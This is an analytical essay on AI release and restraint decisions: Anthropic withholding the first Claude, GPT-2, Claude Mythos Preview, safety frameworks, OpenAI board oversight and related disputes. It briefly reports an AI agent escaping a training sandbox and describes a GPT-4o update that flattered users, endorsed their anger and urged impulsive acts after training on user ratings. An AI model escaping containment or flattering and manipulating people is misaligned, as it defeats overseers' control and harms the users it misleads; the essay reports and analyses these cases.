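Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, at about the time OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, while Anthropic kept Claude from the public until the following March. Anthropic expected an early release to make competitors hurry, while OpenAI thought it was the best way for the developer and the public to learn.

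### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic decided the arms race had begun anyway and it could release Claude. Amodei thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months. He called the choice "very commercially expensive", because Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

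The story flatters Anthropic, and Amodei told it more than three years later, but an older document supports most of it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's release, Anthropic said it had chosen to use the first Claude for safety research instead of deploying it. It generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and it tried to be careful even about demonstrations. It also warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic therefore already had this worry in 2023, though the company was barely a year old at the time of the decision and might have been slow to launch a mass product in any case.

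Anthropic did not want to fall far behind either. It argued that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need to work with them, and that too much caution would leave the most careful developers studying outdated systems. So its policy in 2022 was to build a strong model and hold back the release, which is much weaker restraint than not building one.

Delaying Claude held back a demonstration that the public wanted a chatbot, but it kept no technology from OpenAI, which already had a similar model. If Claude could have been ready by the summer of 2022, Amodei's "few months" are the time between then and ChatGPT's launch. His estimate assumes that Claude would have been a hit, which is far from certain. Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public that September, and no large company reorganized itself in response.

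### Restraint as a costly signal

Any company can say that it cares about safety. In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked how outsiders can tell whether such a company means it. They looked at *costly signals*, statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or political standing, if it fails to keep its word. (The paper was one source of tension between Altman and OpenAI's board, on which Toner then sat, Axios (2023) reported.)

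Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building facilities for testing models. It can take on installment costs, which it must pay later and can't recover. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front but may earn back, such as the cost of research that makes its models easier to interpret.

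"Decoding Intentions" counts Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company accepted a loss of future revenue. The paper argues that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage. It contrasts the delay with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 to describe the model's risks and tests. OpenAI meant the card to show its commitment to safety, but ChatGPT's launch had already given many people a different impression.

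Suppose that by waiting, a company gains reputation worth 2 and loses sales worth 4. A company interested only in profit will not wait. A company that also places a value of 5 on avoiding a race will wait, since 2 + 5 is more than 4. Outsiders can therefore infer from a delay that the company values avoiding a race. They could not infer this if waiting cost less than 2, because both companies would wait, or more than 7, because neither would.

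Anthropic's delay is a weaker signal than its eventual cost suggests, because the strength of the signal depends on the cost the company expected. In 2022, Anthropic had little reason to foresee a market that OpenAI's own employees underestimated by a factor of ten. It also did not publish its explanation until March 2023, too late to influence Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot or Google's announcement of Bard.

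OpenAI seems to have heard about Anthropic's chatbot before releasing ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters story from June 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The sources are anonymous and were recalling the events years afterwards, while the two companies were feuding and preparing to go public. But their account fits Roose's report, from early 2023, that OpenAI's executives set a two-week deadline partly because they feared a rival would release first. Together, the two reports are fairly good evidence that news of Claude hurried OpenAI.

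It is conjecture that OpenAI would otherwise have waited. A rumour about Google might have had the same effect, and Greg Brockman's explanation was that other ways of turning the model into a product had failed, which has nothing to do with Anthropic. If the conjecture is right, though, Anthropic helped cause the launch it was trying not to provoke. Rivals feel no pressure from a model they know nothing about, some from one they hear about, and most from one that millions of people are using. Complete secrecy would have put the least pressure on rivals, but then nobody could have given Anthropic credit for holding the model back. To send the signal, Anthropic would have had to tell OpenAI about both the model and the decision not to release it, and OpenAI would have had to believe that Anthropic would keep to that decision.

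### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI had held back a model of its own, GPT-2, in 2019. GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company announced the model in February but published only a small version, then released larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns).

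OpenAI and its partners used those nine months for research. Outside groups studied whether readers found the text credible and whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output. But in August, six months after the announcement, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy the model and planned to publish the result, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. His decision shows that a request for restraint can work on someone with no obligation to the company, but it made little practical difference because the Brown students' version was available anyway.

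When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Misuse can be hard to detect, but the students' copy had been available for more than two months by then without obvious harm. The fear was probably exaggerated for that model, though the research was still useful for later ones. The nine-month delay did OpenAI very little harm, because the text generator had no paying customers.

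Anthropic had stronger grounds for caution with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it published a 244-page system card for the model but did not intend to release the model itself to the public. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because Mythos was so capable in cybersecurity. The company instead set up Project Glasswing to give selected technology companies access, so that defenders could get ahead before less careful developers had equally capable models.

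This was a response to a model hazard, whereas Anthropic held back the first Claude mainly because of an ecosystem effect. The difference affects what a delay can achieve. If a defender uses Mythos to find a flaw in a program and repairs it, the flaw stays repaired after rivals catch up. A few months without a race leave nothing behind unless somebody uses the time well. (Anthropic did use some of it, for safety research on Claude.)

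Anthropic released its newer models more widely in June, so the public waited about two months. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws Glasswing's members repaired in that time and how soon a rival matched Mythos at attacking software, and neither is clear. Two months would be plenty of time to patch a web service that one company controls, but not the old equipment in hospitals and factories, which owners may update once a year or never.

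Anthropic's motive for holding Mythos back is also in some doubt. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays a theory that Mythos was too expensive to run for everyone, and that Anthropic could release its successors only after signing large deals for more computing power. The evidence for this is thin, and safety and cost could both have been reasons. But if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the public, it gave up few sales by waiting, and the delay is weaker evidence that it will put safety ahead of revenue.

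### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is based on the idea that people cannot work out how to live with a powerful technology until they use it. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, and adapt the economy and the law. If companies kept their systems private for years, the public would eventually face a far more powerful one with no experience of weaker ones.

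Amodei described something similar when he called the unreleased Claude a "one-time overhang". An overhang here is the gap between what companies have built and what they have released. Suppose AI improves by 1 unit a month. If a developer releases a model once a year, the public faces one jump of 12 units. If it releases every four months, the public faces three jumps of 4. AI reaches the same level by the end of the year either way, but the smaller jumps are easier to handle, and the developer can correct a mistake in the first release before making the second.

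OpenAI also argues that real use reveals faults that tests miss. If a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, and a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance. A fault that appears once in a million would very probably escape both trials. It would appear about five times a day if ChatGPT had five million conversations a day, roughly the number of daily visits Roose reported for its early months. The estimates for the trials are optimistic because they assume that testers behave like the public.

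The argument from secrecy is partly about power. If only a few companies and governments know what AI can do, nobody else can prepare for it or object to it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the safer future is one in which power is widely distributed, so that more people can help make society resilient. This is a good argument for letting people see and use the technology, but access gives them less power than OpenAI suggests. Someone with a ChatGPT account can do more than before but has no say in what OpenAI trains next.

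Early release also has benefits that have nothing to do with safety. In an experiment that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in *Science* in 2023, professionals with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time over short writing tasks, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Every month of delay withholds such gains. Delay can protect incumbents too. Google might have kept its chatbot in the laboratory for much longer if no newcomer had moved first. A policy that treated every hurried response by a rival as a harm would come close to treating competition itself as one. (OpenAI was an unusual newcomer, admittedly, with billions of dollars from Microsoft.)

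In *Our principles*, OpenAI says that as well as releasing early, it must make its systems safe and continue technical work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. Its policy also allows for stopping, since it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further".

### What ChatGPT taught, and at what price

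ChatGPT's launch taught OpenAI less about new faults than the argument for releasing early would suggest. Before the launch, its builders worried that people would find ways around the safeguards and did not know how the public would receive it, according to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). Critics soon complained about inaccuracy and bias, but OpenAI already knew of such faults. It mainly learned how much they mattered when millions of people ran into them. A trial with some tens of thousands of people would probably have found the faults nearly as well.

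However, a trial of that kind could have been badly wrong about demand, as OpenAI's early testing was. The most valuable thing OpenAI learned from the launch was how much the public wanted a chatbot, and Google and Microsoft learned this at the same time without releasing anything themselves. Because the same demand gave competitors a reason to hurry, OpenAI could not have learned what to build from any launch without also speeding them up.

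The argument that early release helps society adapt also has a mixed record. ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than earlier models, but it was a very large change for most people, who had never used one. New York City's schools banned it in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May, which suggests that an institution can adjust within months to a technology that takes it by surprise. Supporters of early release can fairly say that the shock would have been smaller if OpenAI had released a chat interface for its models a year sooner, and larger if it had waited for GPT-4.

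The argument for releasing early is weaker when rivals' responses are taken into account. The example with three jumps of 4 assumes that AI improves at the same rate whatever anyone releases. If frequent releases instead provoke a race and raise the rate from 1 unit a month to 1.5, each of the three jumps is 6, still only half of the single annual jump, but society has to cope with 18 units of change over the year instead of 12. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether people struggle more with sudden changes or with the total amount. Schools and courts would probably struggle more with the total, because they take years to rewrite their rules. ChatGPT probably had little effect on the underlying rate, so this objection applies more to a whole industry that releases early than to the one launch.

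Haste also makes it harder to learn from early releases, because a developer needs time to study what is wrong with one model and change the next. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot despite complaints from its trial in India. A company under pressure to release quickly can still win customers through iterative deployment while losing much of the safety benefit it was supposed to bring.

### Altman's call for limits

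On 30 November 2026, four years after the launch, Altman called the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview" and said he was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, he and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that developers should limit how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) becomes relative to people. They argued that better alignment alone would not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could be so far beyond human understanding that people could no longer control it.

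They proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

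(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would score 4, and a perfect model would score 1. OpenAI's published figures are below 1, so they must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) lists 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Most of the drop came in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he did not know what abilities would appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and that OpenAI might not even be testing for them.

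Such a limit would not have affected ChatGPT, whose model has the weakest score on the list. The proposal does address the problem Anthropic faced in 2022, when it alone bore the disadvantages of caution. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the pause followed an AI agent's escape from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. 凤凰网 reported that about five hours before OpenAI published the essay, Anthropic had announced that it would delay the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks.

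These pauses are better evidence of intentions than the essay, because a rival could move ahead during each one. OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its perplexity scores, although competitors can learn from them. That promise could constrain OpenAI a little once there is a threshold to compare the scores with, but at present there is none. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

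## What companies' launch checks examine and what they leave out

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, no leading AI company had a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI later that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies wrote these frameworks to prevent catastrophes, and a chatbot like the original ChatGPT would pass all three today.

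### The frameworks in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it still based its management of the most serious risks on this framework. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

| Company | Capabilities it tests for | Thresholds | Who decides | Do effects on rivals or institutions count? |
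|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" if a model could widen existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No, but a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Set for each danger, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and a trust in some cases | Partly: it must sometimes compare itself with rivals |
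| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with "tracked" levels in some areas | An internal governance body | No |

OpenAI sets a high threshold for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The danger from a race among competitors would be hard to measure, and a race isn't a capability of the model.

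OpenAI also used to test for persuasion, but it removed that category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from dealing with its own part.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering an effect on society, since one of the stated concerns behind it is a sudden shift in the global balance of power. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply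 it by 81. According to a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at cyberattacks, even though the company has no threshold for them. So a company can withhold a model that crosses none of its thresholds, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

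Google's process is harder to judge from outside. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the update overall but says its new governance section is thin and provides limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

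### ChatGPT under the current checks

If OpenAI were preparing to launch the ChatGPT of November 2022 today, it would first have to decide whether the framework applied. The framework covers new frontier models, as well as significant changes in how people can use an existing model if those changes make the earlier assessment out of date. ChatGPT's model was closely related to one already on sale to programmers, but free access and a chat window might count as a significant change, so a careful reviewer would probably run the tests.

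A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if, roughly, it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. ChatGPT at launch would pass this check. It could repeat textbook chemistry, but it also made things up, and a novice could not have told which steps were wrong.

ChatGPT's pass is least clear on cyberattacks, since it did write malware code on request. But a High rating requires something like the ability to automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or to find and exploit serious flaws automatically. ChatGPT's model was weaker even than GPT-4 and far below that level, so it would pass here too. To rate High on self-improvement, a model would have to be comparable to a capable research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, but ChatGPT could not reliably do arithmetic. With no High rating in any category, the framework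 would require no special safeguards and give OpenAI no reason to delay.

ChatGPT would also have been far from Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds. The sabotage threshold depends partly on use, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. ChatGPT would not have met it, however much tens of millions of students and office workers relied on its answers, because typing into a web page did not give it that kind of access.

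The timing of Anthropic's reports would be a bigger problem. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and it analyses a new public model separately only if that model is significantly more capable than those already covered. ChatGPT was not, so under this schedule its analysis could have waited for the next regular report, up to six months after launch. By then, Microsoft and Google had opened their own chatbots to everyone.

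That report can include a "marginal risk and ecosystem analysis", but Anthropic has to write one only if it judges the risk from the whole industry's systems to be high and uses rivals' behaviour as part of its argument for going ahead. Neither condition would have applied in 2022. When both do, Anthropic has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It does not have to estimate whether its release will make competitors rush their own.

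Google's manipulation threshold covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Nothing suggests that the original ChatGPT could do this, so even this threshold, which may seem the most likely to stop a chatbot, probably would not have stopped its release.

Other reviews might catch more. Anthropic leaves some concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google says its framework adds to its wider practices for responsible AI. A product reviewer using such policies should notice malware, bias and invented facts, and an imaginative one would also have foreseen students using ChatGPT for homework. OpenAI's reviewers found many such faults in 2022, but even finding all of them would not have helped them predict how Google would respond to ChatGPT's success.

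### The clauses about competitors

Companies consider competitors in their frameworks mainly as a reason to change their own safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes the best-known clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

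OpenAI reasons that a careless release by someone else raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is sensible up to a point. If anyone can get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, refusing to discuss the same chemistry in ChatGPT protects few people and inconveniences honest chemists. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2022, but it compared ChatGPT with another of its own models, GPT-3.5.

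Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the framework's changes, with some praising its clearer risk categories. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, warned that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the changes, describes the new structure as more sensible but criticizes the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

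An invented example shows how such a clause could spread weak safeguards from one company to others. Four companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. The overall chance of a disaster rises from 1% to 5%. If one of the four then lowers its own figure to 60%, it might add only half a percentage point to that risk, which it could call small, and it would still be more careful than the fifth company. But if all four do the same, they together add two percentage points, and every model on the market is weakly protected. The requirement to stay more careful than the worst rival keeps safeguards from collapsing completely, but the least careful company determines how far the others can lower theirs. OpenAI's test of overall risk would prevent this only if it included other companies' likely responses.

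Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

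Anthropic gives a fuller reason in the policy itself. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then wait until it matches their standard. Neither promise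 covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when all the companies have the most reason to hurry.

Anthropic remains free to pause in that case too, and says it would strongly consider doing so. It has since delayed the training of its next model and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions are good evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped its pledge to avoid ever having to pause. But a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time reassures rivals less than a promise made in advance.

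In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) acknowledges the ecosystem effect more openly than Anthropic's policy does. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As evidence of the benefit, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few recruits have done so. This is plausible, but Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and the account reflects well on the company. A review of ecosystem effects would have to weigh such benefits against the acceleration, and Anthropic's policy gives no method for doing that.

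### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the chatbot excessively eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

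In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI described its launch review in unusual detail. Staff ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, checked for dangerous behaviour, and had experienced testers talk to the model. They then gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. It released the new version because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

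The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI had added a reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI used their approval both as part of the training and as evidence that the training had worked.

This was a model hazard, but it was not on OpenAI's list of severe ones. Keeping persuasion on that list would probably not have helped, because persuasion tests measure whether a model changes people's minds, and this one told people they were right. The reviewers who noticed the problem had simply talked to the model, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the metrics.

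OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said that hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, even if it could not measure them well. The original ChatGPT might well fail that check today because it hallucinated so often. Blocking it would also have delayed the effect on Google, but only incidentally. A more truthful ChatGPT would have given Google at least as much reason to hurry.

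### The mathematicians' protest

In September 2026, correct answers from AI caused trouble for mathematicians. On the 11th, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies were harming their science by pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett).

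The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They complain that a solution used to signal new understanding, which mathematicians then spread through talks, simpler proofs and eventually textbooks, but companies now often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. Mathematicians also give problems to students to develop their skills, and mass-produced answers could, in the declaration's words, "destroy fertile ground".

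More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The article also included a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He suggested that mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs together, as they do with difficult human ones. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will understand the results, but he doesn't explain who will pay people to interpret them.

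Many younger mathematicians worry that AI will hurt their academic careers. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post. One respondent feared that administrators would choose between paying for a professor's AI use and hiring a postdoc at twenty times the cost. Another thought AI was just as likely to increase demand for mathematicians as to reduce it.

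The survey is better evidence that some researchers are alarmed than of how many are. It spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues say it is not a rigorous scientific study. Respondents were not asked to give a reason for their answer about staying in mathematics, though in a survey about AI most presumably had AI in mind. The survey also measures only what researchers expect to lose, whereas a full assessment would have to include what everyone gains from the proofs.

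This would not have been a reason to withhold anything under any of the three frameworks. A correct proof injures nobody, and discouraging a graduate student falls far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Even a broader launch review might have missed the problem if it covered only new models, because a company can publish a proof without releasing the system that found it. On 6 October, less than four weeks after the declaration, OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

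## Approval by the company's board

A board of directors can ask about anything that matters to the company, including how rivals will respond to a launch, while a safety framework covers a fixed list of dangers. OpenAI's outside directors say they did not know ChatGPT was coming, so they had no chance to ask about it.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

Helen Toner first said publicly that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter in May 2024, on a podcast called The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that she gave it as one example of how Altman had withheld information from directors for years. (By "the board" she must have meant the directors from outside, since Altman and Greg Brockman sat on it themselves.)

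Two days later an interviewer asked Altman whether this was accurate. He said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He added that ChatGPT had been a low-key research preview, that its underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. That plan seems to have been for GPT-4, so the board could have discussed it at length without hearing about ChatGPT.

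Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, did not dispute Toner's claim either. He said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues", according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* also quotes him citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had not fired Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That finding concerns why the directors fired him and does not address whether they knew about the launch beforehand.

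The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 added a second witness. Toner said in a recorded deposition that she had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also cover the testimony of Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023. Zilis said that all the directors had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication with them over "that whole massive thing". (The reporter for Local News Matters (2026) connected Toner's complaint with "ChatGPT-4". That was probably a slip, since Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also ties it to ChatGPT.)

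Zilis is not a neutral witness, as she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But her account matches Toner's, and Altman has never said that he told the outside directors about ChatGPT's launch date, so Toner's claim is very probably true.

It is less clear whether the directors would have objected beforehand. The shorter quotation in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) could suggest that they protested before the launch, but nobody would have called it a "massive thing" until it had succeeded. It is also unclear whether Altman broke a rule. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* argues that his silence would be clear misconduct only if the board had told him to report such launches, and nobody has produced evidence that it had.

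### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published "Decoding Intentions", which compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. According to Local News Matters, Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI.

Altman then approached other directors about removing Toner. According to a New York Times report quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, he told them that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to go. McCauley called that "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said more mildly that he had left one director with a misleading impression. Toner says he lied. The evidence comes from her and from unnamed people, and the directors who compared accounts of their conversations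 have not published those accounts.

The directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman, and on 17 November four of them did: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Toner later said they had acted to protect the board's ability to supervise the company, not to slow it down (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). Employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them. By the following Tuesday Altman was back, and Toner and two other directors left the board.

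Altman had a reasonable complaint, since a director can usually raise criticism in the boardroom before she publishes it. But a director who thinks a launch may start a race has to be able to say so without the chief executive trying to remove her. The crisis is also a reason to give boards milder powers than dismissal. Firing Altman put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Mira Murati, then its technology chief. Employees would probably have accepted a month's delay to one product much more calmly.

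### How approval works

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about what nonprofit directors are supposed to do. They do not manage the organisation, he said, but oversee the people who do, and they owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. (Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his evidence is standard.)

If directors are to approve launches, the company first needs a list of decisions that managers cannot take alone. Such lists usually include large acquisitions and new issues of shares, but a launch has to be added, and the wording determines which launches need approval. A rule about new frontier models might not have covered ChatGPT, since OpenAI had built it on a model already on sale. A rule about products expected to reach a million people would not have covered it either, because OpenAI's staff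 expected far fewer. ChatGPT would have needed approval under a rule about the first free public release of a new type of product.

Managers must then tell the directors about each decision on the list and send them papers early enough to read. OpenAI's executives reportedly gave staff two weeks to launch ChatGPT, so managers would have had to send a useful paper almost immediately. Directors also need advice from someone outside the launch team. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, so directors can't simply ask whether a model passed. Finally, they need the power to delay a launch while they get answers.

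In 2022 OpenAI's directors had this last power in principle, because the nonprofit board controlled the company. As far as anyone has shown, the rest was missing. No known rule reserved launches for the board or required managers to report them, and the directors received no paper on ChatGPT. They also had no known adviser of their own, and the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, did not fill that role. McCauley testified that the whole structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

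A similar problem arose in November 2023. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4, without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Musk's lawyers called his statement false. Schizer said that if they were right, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. People can disagree in good faith about whether a revised model needs a new review, which is a good reason to settle the question in writing before a launch date gives anyone an incentive to skip the review.

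### OpenAI's safety committee

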